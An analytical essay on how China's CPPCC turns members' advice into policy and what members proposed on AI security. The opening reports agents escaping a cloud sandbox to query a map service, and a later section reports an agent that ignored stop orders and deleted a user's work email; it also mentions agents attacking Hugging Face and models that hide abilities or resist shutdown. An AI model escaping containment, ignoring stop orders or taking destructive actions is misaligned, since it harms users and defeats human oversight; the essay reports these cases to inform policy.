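An incident reported in October comes closer to testing these readings than any speech. On 14 October, Swarmchasers, an international group of AI safety researchers, reported that agents apparently running on Tencent's cloud had broken out of their sandbox. Between 28 September and 8 October, the agents tried 2,818 times to get data from Alibaba's map service, including the locations of entrances to parks, museums and zoos. Zaobao's *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为 官方提守牢AI安全底线* reports that most attempts failed and that the researchers found no evidence that the agents had got past the service's main bot defences.

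Tencent confirmed two days later that third-party models on its platform had browsed the web unexpectedly. It said the models didn't come from its own Hunyuan team, and that it had found no sign of deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised tighter network controls and closer monitoring of agents. On the same day, a State Council meeting led by Premier Li Qiang called for stronger assessment of AI risks. But the meeting was about progress in spreading AI through the economy, and its wording was too general to conclude that it was responding to the incident.

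The escape did little harm. China's incident rules depend on damage, so a few thousand mostly failed requests for park entrances would probably not require a report. A regulator worried about losing control of AI would still want to know about the escape, because the next agent might seek a more valuable target. A duty to report escapes that caused no damage would be strong evidence that Beijing shares this worry. So would compulsory tests of powerful models that companies use only internally, which the 2023 measures exempt.

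If Chen's platform is built and used mostly against rumours and deepfakes, the sceptics will have a better case. If new rules cover hacking skills but ignore models that deceive their testers, cybersecurity will look like the real motive, as it does in the draft export bans on malicious code. The mandatory standard on agent safety may provide an answer sooner, because its drafters will have to decide whether agents must be shown only to resist attackers and avoid forbidden content, or also to stop when a person tells them to.

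## How does the CPPCC turn members' views into formal advice?

Only the CAC or another body that can make rules could create a duty to report AI agents that escape from a test, even if they do no damage. A member of the CPPCC's National Committee can ask for one in a formal proposal. If the CPPCC accepts the proposal, the ministry must reply. It may announce a new rule, or only thank the member and promise to pay attention to the problem.

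### Who sits on the National Committee

The committee's March 2026 session drew 2,059 of the 2,125 members expected, according to China Information News (2026), the newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics. Members come from 34 "sectors". The CPPCC's charter (2018) lists political parties, people of no party, mass organisations, ethnic minorities, people from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, and specially invited individuals. The parties include the Communist Party and eight small ones that accept its leadership. Members who spoke to People's Daily (2026) at the end of the session included the chairman of a robotics group in Wuhu, the president of an opera academy and the deputy mayor of a small town in Hainan.

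The public doesn't elect CPPCC members. In *Expertise and Responsiveness in People's Political Consultative Conferences* (2024), Felix Wiebrecht, a political scientist at the University of Liverpool, describes how members are selected for the provinces' own consultative conferences. The Communist Party's United Front Work Department leads an internal process of recommending and reviewing candidates. Candidates must be politically loyal, and among those who are, occupation matters a great deal because the Party wants the membership to look both diverse and expert. About 60 per cent of members are outside the Party, and in Hainan only about 40 per cent keep their seats after a five-year term.

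"United front" is the Party's name for its work of organising and winning over people who aren't members, such as private entrepreneurs, scientists and religious leaders. The CPPCC declared the founding of the People's Republic in September 1949, while standing in for a legislature. The NPC took over as the legislature in 1954, leaving the CPPCC with united front work and consultation.

### What members can say

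Members have some freedom to criticise. The charter gives the CPPCC three functions: consulting on major policies, exercising "democratic oversight" of how officials carry them out, and taking part in the discussion of state affairs. This oversight consists of comments, criticisms and suggestions. The CPPCC can't summon a minister, annul a rule or withhold a budget.

The Party also decides the purpose of the consultation. Its regulations on political consultation (2022) put this work under the "centralised and unified leadership" of the Central Committee, which sets its general direction. They also call for frank discussion, and the Party probably means both requirements. A member may tell a ministry that its policy is failing or overlooks a group of people, but may not say that the Party should stop setting the policy.

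The chair, Wang Huning, regularly tells members which subjects to work on. At a meeting in September 2026, he asked for advice on advanced manufacturing, supply chains, farming, education and basic research (Xinhua, *Political advisors told to work for central tasks of Party, state*, 2026). The CPPCC also publishes suggested topics for proposals and briefs members on official concerns. Xinhua doesn't list AI security among the meeting's subjects, but members may choose their own, and some have written about AI security.

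These arrangements usually make open refusal unnecessary. Someone likely to demand an independent regulator for political content would probably not have passed the review for a seat.

### From a draft to a reply

Suppose a computer scientist on the committee wants companies to report every escape by an AI agent. She can write the proposal alone or with other members. Guizhou province's rules on proposals (2024), which cite the national rules as a basis, also allow a party, a mass organisation, a sector or one of the CPPCC's special committees to submit a collective proposal. An NPC deputy generally needs 30 co-sponsors to introduce a bill, so the CPPCC is the easier route for one person with an idea.

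The Committee on Proposals then reviews the proposal and can accept it, merge it with a similar one, or pass it on as an "opinion or suggestion", a less formal category. The deadline for proposals at the March 2026 session was 8 p.m. on 5 March, the second day, so members must have written most of them before the session began.

After the session, the CPPCC sends accepted proposals to the bodies responsible. It held a meeting on this in late March 2025, chaired by Shi Taifeng, a Politburo member, according to Xinhua's *Meeting on handling proposals from annual political advisory session held in Beijing* (2025). The computer scientist's proposal would probably go to the CAC, perhaps with the industry ministry as a second respondent. Some proposals from national members go to local governments instead. Beijing's municipal rules (2014) make the mayor responsible for how the city handles these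 proposals.

Wiebrecht reports that provincial departments have five months to reply. Their replies tend to be long and explain the current law, what the department has already done and the obstacles it faces. The member then fills in a form rating the department's attitude, its reply and the action it promises. If she is dissatisfied, the department is supposed to offer further discussion. Her rating counts in the officials' performance reviews, which gives them a reason to telephone her before they reply and may also give them a reason to promise more than they can deliver.

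The CPPCC selects a few subjects as key proposals and follows them up. Its special committees share this work under a plan set by the chair and vice-chairs. On 30 November 2026 the leadership heard a report on how the year's key proposals had fared, according to Xinhua's *China's top political advisor urges strengthening Party building in CPPCC* (2026). If our computer scientist's idea were selected, senior people would ask the CAC about it more than once, though the CAC could still refuse.

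### What 99.9 per cent measures

On 4 March 2026, CPPCC vice-chair He Baoxiang presented the latest annual figures, which cover the period since the previous March session.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals received | 5,992 | |
| Accepted | 5,061 | 84% of those received |
| Answered | About 5,056 | 99.9% of those accepted |
| Key proposals followed up | 76 items | About 1.5% of those accepted |
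| Named "outstanding" | 100 | About 2% of those accepted |

The answer rate leaves out the 931 proposals that the CPPCC received but did not accept. If they were included, it would be about 84 per cent. He's report doesn't break the 931 down, but the review of the March 2026 session suggests that proposals that aren't accepted have often not been rejected on their merits. The committee accepted 5,005 of the 5,865 proposals that arrived by the deadline. It merged 451, more than half of the rest, which duplicated other proposals, and turned the remaining 409 into opinions and suggestions.

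Allowing for rounding, 99.9 per cent means that between three and seven accepted proposals had no answer yet. Departments have to answer, so the figure mostly measures whether they obey the rule. Provinces report similar results. Shanxi's conference accepted 1,046 proposals in 2025, and all of them were dealt with, according to China Daily's *13th Shanxi Provincial Committee of CPPCC reports on 2025 proposal work* (2026).

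Individual members wrote 4,578 of the accepted proposals, a little over two per seat. The other 483 were collective, including 347 from the small parties' central committees and the national federation of industry and commerce. The CPPCC would like fewer, better proposals, and a 2018 guideline that Wiebrecht quotes encourages members to concentrate on one or two good ones a year.

The list of outstanding proposals rewards quality, but the CPPCC National Committee (2026) says it also considers recommendations from the bodies that handled the proposals. A ministry is more likely to recommend an idea it found useful than one that embarrassed it. A place on the list is therefore some evidence that a ministry welcomed a proposal, but weak evidence that the proposal changed the ministry's position.

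### Why a reply is not adoption

Wiebrecht's study of Hainan is the most useful evidence on what the replies contain. Hainan was the only province whose government responses he could obtain. He randomly sampled 2,473 of the 5,446 proposals that members there submitted between 2005 and 2019, then split them into 9,589 separate suggestions, since a proposal often contains several. Three coders graded the government's response to each suggestion from 1 to 5. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of how the CAC might answer the computer scientist.

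| Grade | What the department commits to | A possible answer on escaped agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | It has already acted, or explains how and when it will | The incident rules will cover escapes from next June |
| 4 | Support in general terms | The CAC will strengthen its monitoring of agents |
| 3 | More research before it decides | Experts are studying the question |
| 2 | It agrees but can't act for now | The reporting centre lacks the staff |
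| 1 | It rejects the suggestion | Existing rules are sufficient |

All five grades of reply would count as answers in the 99.9 per cent figure. Most replies in Hainan were grade 4, full of verbs like "strengthen", "develop" and "explore". Far fewer were grade 5, and fewer still were grade 2. Outright rejections were rare. A member whose proposal made four suggestions could get a firm promise on the least important one and vague support for the other three, and the CPPCC would still record the proposal as answered.

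Even a grade 5 doesn't prove that the member had influence. In one of Wiebrecht's examples, a member asked for traffic lights at a junction and the city replied that it had since installed them. The city may have acted on the proposal or may have already planned the lights, and Wiebrecht acknowledges that his method can't separate the two. He describes a stronger case from Guangzhou, where a member proposed in 2017 that family-based pension services should include disabled people. The city's consultative conference brought the disabled persons' federation, the civil affairs bureau and the finance bureau together to settle the details, and the civil affairs bureau drafted a plan that did what the member had asked.

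National officials' claims also vary in strength, as the verbs in He's report show. Departments "absorbed" proposals on school bullying when they revised laws and regulations. Proposals on carbon accounting "found expression" in a policy document on the carbon market. Many others only "provided reference", including those on combining AI with industry. He gives no count for any of the three groups.

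In Hainan, members who cited existing laws in their proposals got more favourable replies, and those who used statistics were more likely to get a concrete commitment. Quoting Xi Jinping or the Party Congress brought no clear advantage, and neither did Party membership. But the conference's own leaders got better answers than ordinary members, perhaps because they help to set its agenda.

Surprisingly, academics did worse than government officials. Fewer than half of their proposals cited evidence, and only a third mentioned existing laws. Wiebrecht suspects the academics' weaker showing may be peculiar to Hainan, where universities are less developed. That is plausible, but it can't be checked without replies from other provinces. Either way, the computer scientist would be wise to cite the CAC's incident measures and count the escapes.

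The results from Hainan may not hold for the national government. A provincial transport department deciding on a junction has less to lose than a national regulator deciding what technology companies must disclose. I expect vague support to be at least as common at the national level, but Wiebrecht's data don't cover it.

### Meetings, inspections and internal reports

Besides submitting proposals, members can give officials their views in person at consultative events. The National Committee held 98 of these events in 2025, according to CGTN's *CPPCC handled 99.9% of 5,061 registered proposals in 2025* (2026). The charter requires an annual plan for them, so a member who wants to discuss an urgent problem may find that the year's events are already set aside for other subjects.

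The biweekly consultation symposium is one of the regular formats. The CPPCC's leaders adopted revised rules for it on 25 May 2026, but Xinhua's *China's national political advisory body holds leadership meeting* (2026) doesn't describe the changes. Special consultative sessions are larger. Xinhua's *Chinese national political advisors discuss boost for education, technology and talent building* (2026) reports that nearly 100 members attended one on education, science and talent on 19 May, and that 22 members and experts spoke. Shen Yiqin, one of the State Council's senior leaders, also addressed the session. Speakers there reach someone who can instruct ministries, which a written proposal may never do, but 22 speeches leave little time for argument.

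Members also go on inspections and surveys, and some turn what they see into proposals. The CPPCC National Committee's *2025 highlights* (2026) describes consultations and briefings linked to proposal work, including some on the digital economy and the national standards system.

Reports on "social conditions and public sentiment", internal documents that carry opinions and warnings to Party and state bodies, are harder to track. CGTN says the National Committee received 75,648 "submissions" in 2025 and adopted 17,223, or 23 per cent. CGTN doesn't say what the submissions were, but they were probably these reports, since it counts proposals separately. "Adopted" may mean only that an office used the material in a bulletin for officials.

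The CPPCC also passes some good proposals upwards as internal reports, according to He. The computer scientist's idea could therefore reach a senior leader without outsiders being able to find out, even if the CAC's written reply was lukewarm.

### Advisers or co-opted elites?

Officially, this process is a distinctively Chinese form of democracy. China Daily's *Introduction to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024) calls the CPPCC a specialised body for "socialist consultative democracy", in which the Party hears from every part of society before and after it decides. This model emphasises consultation and consensus and excludes competition for power.

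Many scholars have instead seen the CPPCC as a way to keep influential people loyal. Yan Xiaojun of the University of Hong Kong studied local conferences in *Regime inclusion and the resilience of authoritarianism* (2011). His research drew on records of the daily work of one county-level conference, according to the Harvard-Yenching Institute. Wiebrecht cites Yan for the view that the conferences bring important social groups into the regime, first the small parties and more recently private entrepreneurs. A factory owner with a seat gains status and contacts, and has less reason to organise against the Party.

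In *Working for Harmony and Innovation?*, Rebekka Sagild and Anna Ahlers (2019) examined the CPPCC's history, how it selects members and how members see their own role, to ask whether they are honorary officials or policy advisers. They describe the original idea as an exchange in which selected members get limited access to policy-making in return for at least a public show of loyalty. This exchange gives members both roles, although critics call the CPPCC a "flower vase", meaning that it is decorative. The Party has a reason to want real advice from people whose loyalty it has already checked.

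Wiebrecht's data allow a partial test of co-optation. If departments used policy concessions to win over outsiders, members who don't belong to the Party should have received better replies, but they didn't. That counts against the idea that the government uses policy to gain loyalty. It does little to weaken Yan's argument, though, because a seat or a long, respectful letter from a government department can be enough of a reward.

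Other research also finds that the advice is useful within limits. Chen Zhouwang and Zhao Wenjie of Fudan University studied proposals that Shanghai's conference chose to publish between 2012 and 2020. In *以协商实现治理* (2021), they conclude that proposals help to gather opinion, find specific remedies and improve how officials carry out policy, but that their quality varies a good deal by subject. The sample probably makes the institution look better than it is, since the conference picked it. *Filtering Representation* (2026), a conference paper based on text analysis, finds that members' input and elite preferences develop together and align with the regime's priorities. That pattern would appear whether leaders listened to members or members wrote what leaders wanted to hear.

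In *Authoritarian Deliberation in China*, Baogang He and Mark Warren distinguish democracy, which gives people powers such as votes, from deliberation, which works by persuasion. A government can allow deliberation without democracy, a mixture they call authoritarian deliberation. This fits the Hainan findings better than either the official account or the "flower vase" view, because departments there responded to evidence and law but kept the decision for themselves.

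It also suggests that advice has a better chance when it is narrow and technical. For example, the CAC could add escaped agents to its incident rules without giving up any power. But letting an outside body review the CAC's decisions would require the Party to share control, and statistics are unlikely to persuade it to do that.

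## What have CPPCC members proposed on AI risk?

CPPCC members who warned about AI in 2025 and 2026 talked mostly about hacking, leaked data and fraud. The two best known, Qi Xiangdong and Zhou Hongyi, each founded a cybersecurity company. Other members worried more that China was short of computing power or too dependent on foreign technology. A former industry minister wanted the government to rehearse for AI accidents.

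### Proposals and press remarks

Newspapers tend to write "proposed" both for formal proposals, which a ministry has to answer if they are accepted, and for interview remarks, which nobody has to answer. On this evidence, Zhou's ideas on AI security are press remarks. *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (Ma, 2026) describes a "comprehensive framework" but mentions no written submission, and the photograph with the article shows Zhou answering reporters' questions at the Great Hall of the People. The proposal he submitted on 4 March, apparently in 2026, was about computing power, according to *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power* (Lv and Zhu). He may have put the security ideas into another proposal, since members can submit several.

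| Member | Professional position | How the ideas appeared | Who is asked to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi Xiangdong | Chairman of Qi-Anxin, a security company | Submissions in 2025 and 2026; an article and interviews | Mostly unnamed |
| Zhou Hongyi | Founder of 360, a security company | Proposal on computing power; press remarks on security | The government; "relevant departments" |
| Miao Wei | Former industry minister | Newspaper article, 2026 | Several unnamed departments |
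| Li Jinghong | Professor at Tsinghua University | Planned proposal, 2025 | The NPC, by implication |
| Lü Hongbing | Partner at Grandall Law Firm | Planned suggestion, 2025 | The State Council, by implication |
| Zhang Yi | Partner at King & Wood Mallesons, a law firm | Press remarks, 2025 | The NPC, by implication |
| Guo Yufeng | Deputy general manager of Phytium, a chipmaker | Proposal, apparently 2026 | Unnamed |
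| He Han | Chair of Tianyu Digital Technology | Interview, 2026 | "Relevant departments" |
| Wang Jing | Chief executive of Newland Technology Group | Interview, 2026 | Regulators, companies and research institutes |
| Xue Hui | Security researcher at Alibaba | Proposal to Hangzhou's conference, 2026 | Unnamed |

The press accounts rarely name a ministry. This matters less for a formal proposal, because the CPPCC chooses the recipient after accepting it. But ministries can easily ignore a remark to a reporter that doesn't name one of them.

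### Qi Xiangdong's guardrails

At the 2025 session, Qi made proposals on AI security and the software industry, according to China Daily's *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures* (2025). He named data breaches and fraud as the risks, and said Qi-Anxin had detected many attacks on DeepSeek when its model became popular that winter. The article describes his remedies only in general terms, as better technology, better policies and more applications.

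Qi's 2026 submission was more specific. In an article for the Chinese-language Global Times, *锚定AI+场景需求，护航智能经济新形态* (2026), he wrote that he had brought two suggestions to the March session, one on entrepreneurial spirit and the other on upgrading network security. The second covered four areas: end-to-end supervision of AI applications, protection of digital assets, control of identities and permissions, and the ability to fight off attackers. He argued that existing defences were outdated in all four.

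The word "guardrails" comes from his interviews. He told China Electronics News (2026), in *为AI预设“安全护栏”非常有必要*, that developers should build security into every stage of an AI application's life, that the rules should make clear what is forbidden and who is responsible, and that defenders should use AI to counter AI threats. He was most specific about robots. An attacker can corrupt the data a robot uses to make decisions, or break in through its software, parts or cloud connection and make it move dangerously. Because robots operate in the open, someone nearby can also hijack a robot's signal or load a program onto it.

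In the Global Times article, Qi blamed the new risks mainly on AI becoming "superhuman" (超人化) and gave an example from the American company Meta. Meta's head of safety was using OpenClaw to tidy a mailbox when the agent ignored an instruction not to act without approval. It also ignored three orders to stop and deleted all the work email. This is probably the mailbox accident that 香港01 reported without naming the program. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) summarises Qi as warning that AI with superhuman abilities and broad permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks far easier.

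The story supports a narrower claim, since deleting email takes no superhuman ability and the user had given the agent access. Of Qi's four upgrades, control of permissions would have helped most, because an agent that cannot delete messages does no harm by ignoring an order. A product that looks for intruders might have missed the problem, because the mailbox's owner had given the agent access. Qi's example is also a good argument for a reliable stop button, which his summary of the proposal doesn't mention.

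### Zhou Hongyi's "hacker agents"

According to Ma, Zhou warned reporters that "hacker agents" had turned a contest between people into an unequal one between people and machines. He said that traditional defences lack the intelligence to keep up and that AI systems bring new weaknesses of their own. He wanted the state to support companies with both security and AI skills, so that they could develop "security agents" to deal with software flaws and trace attacks. Critical infrastructure and networks that connect factories would use these agents first.

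Zhou made a similar argument at an industry meeting on 19 April, where he said he expected China to have around ten billion agents within three to five years, or about seven per person. 环球网's *周鸿祎谈AI风险* (2026) reports that he called for using models to govern models (以模治模). He also wants many of those agents to be built, and in March he asked departments to set up public platforms where small companies could develop agents cheaply.

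Zhou's diagnosis gained support four months after the March session, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although no criminal had sent them. The case for his remedy is weaker, because a security agent that repairs flaws in a power company's network needs deep access to it, and an attacker who took over the agent would gain the same access. Zhou recognises that AI systems introduce new risks, but neither account of his remarks explains how to keep the defending agents under control.

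### Should people who sell security advise on it?

Qi and Zhou both recommended things that their companies sell. The phrase "both security and AI capabilities" fairly describes Zhou's company, 360. In the interview about guardrails, China Electronics News also reported that Qi-Anxin had built an integrated defence for robots and offered to test them for weaknesses. Qi said the company's AI platform judged security events with more than 95 per cent accuracy and had cut response times from days to minutes. At that rate, a platform that judged 10,000 events a day could still get nearly 500 wrong, and a buyer would want to know how many of those were missed attacks. Qi wrote openly in his own article that the "smart economy" was releasing enormous demand for security.

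Both men recommend using AI to defend against AI, but their agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears. They share a business background, and both would gain if ministries took the advice. China Daily credits Qi, too, with founding 360, where he became chief executive in 2005. He started Qi-Anxin in 2014.

There are still good reasons to listen to them. Security companies see attacks on their customers that officials may hear about only later, if at all, as with the attacks on DeepSeek. Qi says he never makes a suggestion without first visiting the people it concerns. The reports also disclose each man's commercial interest by naming his company beside his title. People who don't sell security products share much of the diagnosis. The CAC's Wang Lihong worries about agents with access to whole computers, and TC260 recommends separate identities and limited permissions.

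Qi's and Zhou's companies sell security products, so a ministry has more reason to trust the two advisers about the threat than about what to buy. It could check whether a recommendation goes against the adviser's commercial interests. Public tests comparing security products would be uncomfortable for both companies, and so would making vendors pay when their products miss an attack. Published accounts of what Qi and Zhou asked for include neither idea. They also don't include the cheapest precaution, which is to avoid using an agent where an ordinary program would work. A ministry could also use Qi's knowledge without guaranteeing him customers by requiring a level of protection and letting companies decide how to reach it.

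### Miao Wei's emergency drills

Miao Wei, a former industry minister, has no such company to promote. He now sits on the CPPCC's Standing Committee and is a vice-chair of its economic affairs committee. He set out his ideas in a People's Daily article on 11 March 2026, which Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026) translates at length. Nothing in the article indicates that he also submitted them as a proposal. Most of it is about strengthening industry, which reflects his long experience of promoting manufacturing, and he discusses risk in the last third.

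Miao supports sandboxes because AI products are "black boxes" whose output nobody can fully explain. He would limit the scale and setting of each trial. He points to a data training base in Beijing's economic development zone, which has offered companies computing power, data and help with compliance in one place since 2024. He wants clear rules on how companies enter, operate in and leave such schemes, and he wants the response to an incident to depend on its severity.

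His other main proposal is an emergency mechanism involving several departments, with regular drills in fields such as self-driving cars, medicine and finance. The drills would simulate poisoned models, inputs designed to fool a model, and deepfakes. If someone poisoned a diagnostic model used by 50 hospitals, for example, the first hospital to notice would have to switch it off and treat its patients some other way, and the developer would have to find the bad data. A drill would show whether anyone knows who is responsible for warning the other 49 hospitals.

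Miao doesn't say which department should lead, although the CAC, the industry ministry and the police could all claim the role. His scenarios all begin with a human attacker. It would be useful to add one in which an agent ignores orders to stop, since that would test the same mechanism when there is no attacker to pursue.

The general idea was not new. AI Safety in China finds the same combination of monitoring, early warning and emergency response in the Five-Year Plan published at the 2026 session, and traces it to remarks by Xi Jinping in April 2025. Miao's drills and his choice of industries are more original.

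He also argued that AI had not yet replaced workers on a large scale and would create new occupations, as cars did while putting carriage drivers out of work. He proposed retraining, better social security and more leave. Tracking People's Daily is less confident about the comparison, because AI threatens more than the dirty and dangerous jobs that earlier machines took over.

### Who wanted a law in 2025?

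Li Jinghong of Tsinghua planned to propose an "AI Promotion Law", Global Times' *Multiple lawmakers, political advisors focus on AI-related topics* (2025) reported just before that year's session. Li mentioned public unease about self-driving taxis, fears for jobs and illegal uses of AI, mainly as obstacles to innovation. The law would have covered employment protection and copyright, as well as data supply, training and international cooperation.

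Lü Hongbing thought a law would take too long. He wanted the government to deal first with the matters that most concerned the public, through administrative regulations, which the State Council can issue without waiting for the legislature. That would put binding rules in place sooner, though legislators would have less say in them.

Zhang Yi, also a lawyer, gave more attention to harm. In China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025), he cited discriminatory algorithmic decisions, privacy breaches and weak data security, and called for legislation to balance security with development. He said a hacked AI system could endanger personal information, public order and even national security, and that building an AI security framework should be a priority. TC260 had published its voluntary framework six months earlier, so Zhang presumably wanted something stronger. His firm and Lü's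 could both expect work from new rules, as law firms usually can, but that interest is much more diffuse than a security company's.

The same newspaper article mentions Wu Yiqin, a CPPCC member who wanted stronger copyright protection. It also quotes Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi, on people who used AI to imitate his voice. Lei is an NPC deputy, so his complaint isn't evidence of what CPPCC members think.

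A year later Wang Jing of Newland told China Electronics News that ethical rules lagged behind the technology, and that unclear rules left some companies afraid to use AI while others misused it. Wang proposed a single code of ethics for research, design and use. Wang also wanted institutions to consider ethics and risk control when assessing their researchers, which would give engineers a career reason to report faults. Wang proposed tolerating some ethical mistakes as well, so the scheme would need to specify which ones.

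### Members who put growth first

Other members worried more about falling behind. In *四位全国政协委员畅谈2025科技新趋势*, Zhang Yunquan, a computing researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told 马, 樊 and colleagues (2025) that a shortage of high-end computing power was slowing China's models. He wanted faster construction of advanced facilities combining supercomputing with AI computing. In China Daily's *China's AI development strategy focuses on societal impact and economic growth* (2026), Wang Jian, an AI scholar, stressed AI's role in advancing society.

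In his formal proposal, Zhou asked the government to coordinate computing power for running models rather than training them, put it near industrial centres, and encourage Chinese companies to design chips for it.

Members often present this kind of growth policy as security. He Han of Tianyu warned that most Chinese AI still relies on foreign open-source software and algorithms, so a foreign developer could cut off access by closing its best model or barring Chinese users. He Han proposed remedies including patient investment, a national software system that works across different Chinese chips, and government purchases to get that system into use. Huo Jinhua told the CPPCC's plenary meeting on 7 March 2026 that home-grown, "risk-controllable" basic technologies underpin national security, according to Xinhua's *CPPCC National Committee holds 2nd plenary meeting of annual session* (2026).

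Guo Yufeng of Phytium combined the two concerns in one proposal. Lv and Zhu report that less than 40 per cent of the core hardware and software in China's advanced industrial control systems is domestic. Guo wanted pilot projects in power and chemicals that would replace the chip, the operating system and the application together, and a fund or similar mechanism to compensate for the risk of switching. Phytium makes central processors and could expect to supply some of these projects. It would gain few sales from Guo's other two requests, which were for legal limits on what agents may do and clear liability for accidents with self-driving cars.

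Local conferences also ask for investment. In *聚力攻坚 协同创新 加快人工智能赋能重点领域高质量发展* (2026), Xing Xin, speaking for the Xi'an conference, asked Shaanxi province to open up medical, weather and transport data to model developers. The city also wanted major provincial projects to use local AI products.

### Two members in Hangzhou

*AI takes center stage at Hangzhou two sessions* (2026) reports both kinds of advice from Hangzhou's conference in January 2026. Qi Minmin, who runs a hospital that could benefit from his proposal, wanted public hospitals to adopt AI faster for diagnosis, imaging and surgery, with policy incentives and shared data.

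Xue Hui of Alibaba wanted more caution about agents on mobile phones, which can operate an app by imitating a person's taps and swipes. If an agent pays the wrong shop, the customer may not know whether to complain to the phone's maker, the agent's developer or the app's operator. Xue asked for clear boundaries between the three and stricter rules on payments and identity checks, but he didn't want regulation to stifle the technology.

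His advice is sensible, but it also suits his employer, Alibaba, which runs large shopping apps. Another company's agent could compare prices for Alibaba's customers and send them elsewhere. A rule that made agents ask permission before entering an app would protect users' accounts, but it might also protect Alibaba from competition. The city would have to write the rule narrowly enough to protect accounts without limiting competition too much, which is easier if it covers only payments and identity, as Xue suggested.

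### Has the CPPCC itself held a consultation on AI security?

No public record has emerged of a CPPCC consultation devoted to AI security. The nearest was a biweekly consultative meeting on 31 July 2026, chaired by Wang Huning, on the "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy. According to China Daily's *CPPCC members discuss advancing 'AI Plus' initiative* (2026), Wang asked members to study risk prevention along with innovation and the use of AI in industry. Twelve members spoke, and their proposals included better regulation, regular risk monitoring and early warning.

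Officials from the planning agency, the science ministry and the industry ministry briefed the members and discussed the subject with them. China Daily doesn't list any from the CAC. That makes sense for a meeting about industry, but the regulator most likely to act on the security advice may not have attended.

Earlier CPPCC meetings dealt less directly with AI risk. Xinhua's *CPPCC members discuss AI application* (2024) covers a remote seminar on using AI to modernise industry, and Xinhua's *Wang Huning highlights role of sci-tech innovation in driving high-quality development* (2025) covers a session on innovation in general. The CPPCC may have discussed AI security at a less publicised event, but its leaders have repeatedly chosen to hold prominent meetings about applying technology, and the July meeting treated security as one condition for applying it.

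### Which risks do members rarely mention?

These members raise cyberattacks more often than any other risk. Qi and Zhou base their case on them, Zhang Yi thought they could threaten national security, and Miao's drills include poisoned models. Privacy and data security come up nearly as often, followed by dependence on foreign technology and who is liable when an AI system causes harm. Companies already face several of these problems, and most of the members quoted on them come from companies or law firms.

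Members raise loss of control much less often. Qi raised it directly, and Guo's request for limits on agents comes close. In the published accounts, no member asks for action on AI that helps make biological weapons, models that hide their abilities from testers, or AI that speeds up its own development, though Framework 3.0 covers all three. The accounts also don't mention the powerful models that companies use only internally, which the CAC's filing rules exempt. They hardly mention political content, the main focus of those rules, apart from Miao's reference to "value infiltration". Members may see little need to ask for controls that the CAC already enforces.

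Reporters tend to interview famous executives, so these members are a poor sample of the people behind nearly 6,000 proposals a year. A virologist could have submitted a proposal on biological weapons without any press coverage, and the CPPCC can pass sensitive ideas upwards in internal reports. Most of the 2026 remarks also date from March, before the attack on Hugging Face and TC260's listing of models that resist shutdown as a risk. If members still ask mainly for better firewalls and more chips in March 2027, it will be harder to attribute the omission to timing.

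## Does the advice reach policy?

By November 2026, Chinese authorities had issued plans or guidance on preparing for AI emergencies, securing AI agents, and legislating on AI, all of which CPPCC members had asked for. Their proposals may have contributed. But the CPPCC briefs members on official concerns, so they often recommend what officials are already working on, and a proposal may have had no effect on the policy that followed it.

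A strong claim that a suggestion influenced policy would need to meet four conditions. The member must have made the suggestion before officials settled the policy. The policy must repeat something distinctive in the suggestion, such as an odd phrase or a particular number, and not merely its subject. A ministry's reply or another official document must name the proposal. Finally, neither a more powerful person nor an outside event can explain the change just as well.

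Suppose the computer scientist on the National Committee proposes a requirement to report escaped agents within six hours, and the CAC then writes a six-hour deadline into its incident rules. Few people would think this was a coincidence, even if the CAC didn't cite her. If the CAC only promises to watch agents more closely, she can claim little credit, because nearly everyone who works on AI security wants that.

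This test will miss some real influence, because members' internal reports are not public and an official can pick up an idea at a CPPCC meeting without recording where it came from. If a case fails the test, influence is unproven but still possible.

### Emergency plans and the Politburo

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, came out at the Two Sessions in March 2026. AI Safety in China counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan. In the previous plan, officials treated AI mainly as a field of research, and now they mostly want industry to use it. They list some technical priorities, including agents and swarm intelligence, and want to explore "pathways" towards 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) or general-purpose AI.

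On safety, the previous plan referred briefly to technical innovation. The new one has provisions in several sections, covering algorithm registration, security assessments, ethics and legislation, and refers repeatedly to AI's effect on jobs. It also includes a promise to manage risk throughout a system's life, with "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response".

Miao Wei's proposed emergency mechanism, with regular drills, would fit under that promise. But his article appeared on 11 March, during the meetings at which the plan was published. The Party's Central Committee had adopted its recommendations for the plan the previous October, and ministries had spent months on the text.

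The plan's wording is much more likely to have come from Xi Jinping. On 25 April 2025, at a study session on AI held by the Politburo (the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders), he called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The plan follows his wording closely. An official drafting a Five-Year Plan has every reason to use the General Secretary's phrase, and so did Miao, who was writing in the Party's main newspaper.

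Other documents from the session support this explanation. Premier Li Qiang included "improving AI governance" in the government's annual work report, where such language had not appeared before. The NDRC, the planning agency, promised to speed up work on a "risk prevention and control framework" for AI safety, after only briefly mentioning safety and ethics a year earlier. Before the members arrived in Beijing, the leadership had evidently decided to give the subject more weight.

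The plan's examples of AI risk don't match the members' concerns very well either. It gives only three: data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Members said a lot about data and fraud, but their most common worry was hacking, which is not among the examples.

Miao may still have influenced the details. Xi's formula is general and doesn't mention drills, medicine, finance or self-driving cars. A later rule requiring hospitals and banks to rehearse for a poisoned model would be distinctive enough to count as evidence of Miao's influence. Even then, a former industry minister has other ways to reach the people who draft rules, so his CPPCC seat might not be the reason they listened.

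### Agents between March and September

The case for influence looks stronger on agents, because the advice came before the policy. In March 2026 Qi Xiangdong argued for guardrails, including tighter control of permissions, in an interview with China Electronics News. The CAC and other departments published their opinions on agents in May, and in September TC260 made permissions central to its scheme for managing agents.

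Others had addressed agents before Qi, however. In September 2025, Geopolitechs listed the development of models into agents among the changes that had prompted version 2.0 of the framework. The software industry association issued its standard on agent behaviour the next month. CNCERT/CC published its notice on OpenClaw in the same month as Qi's interview, but it was concerned about the program itself.

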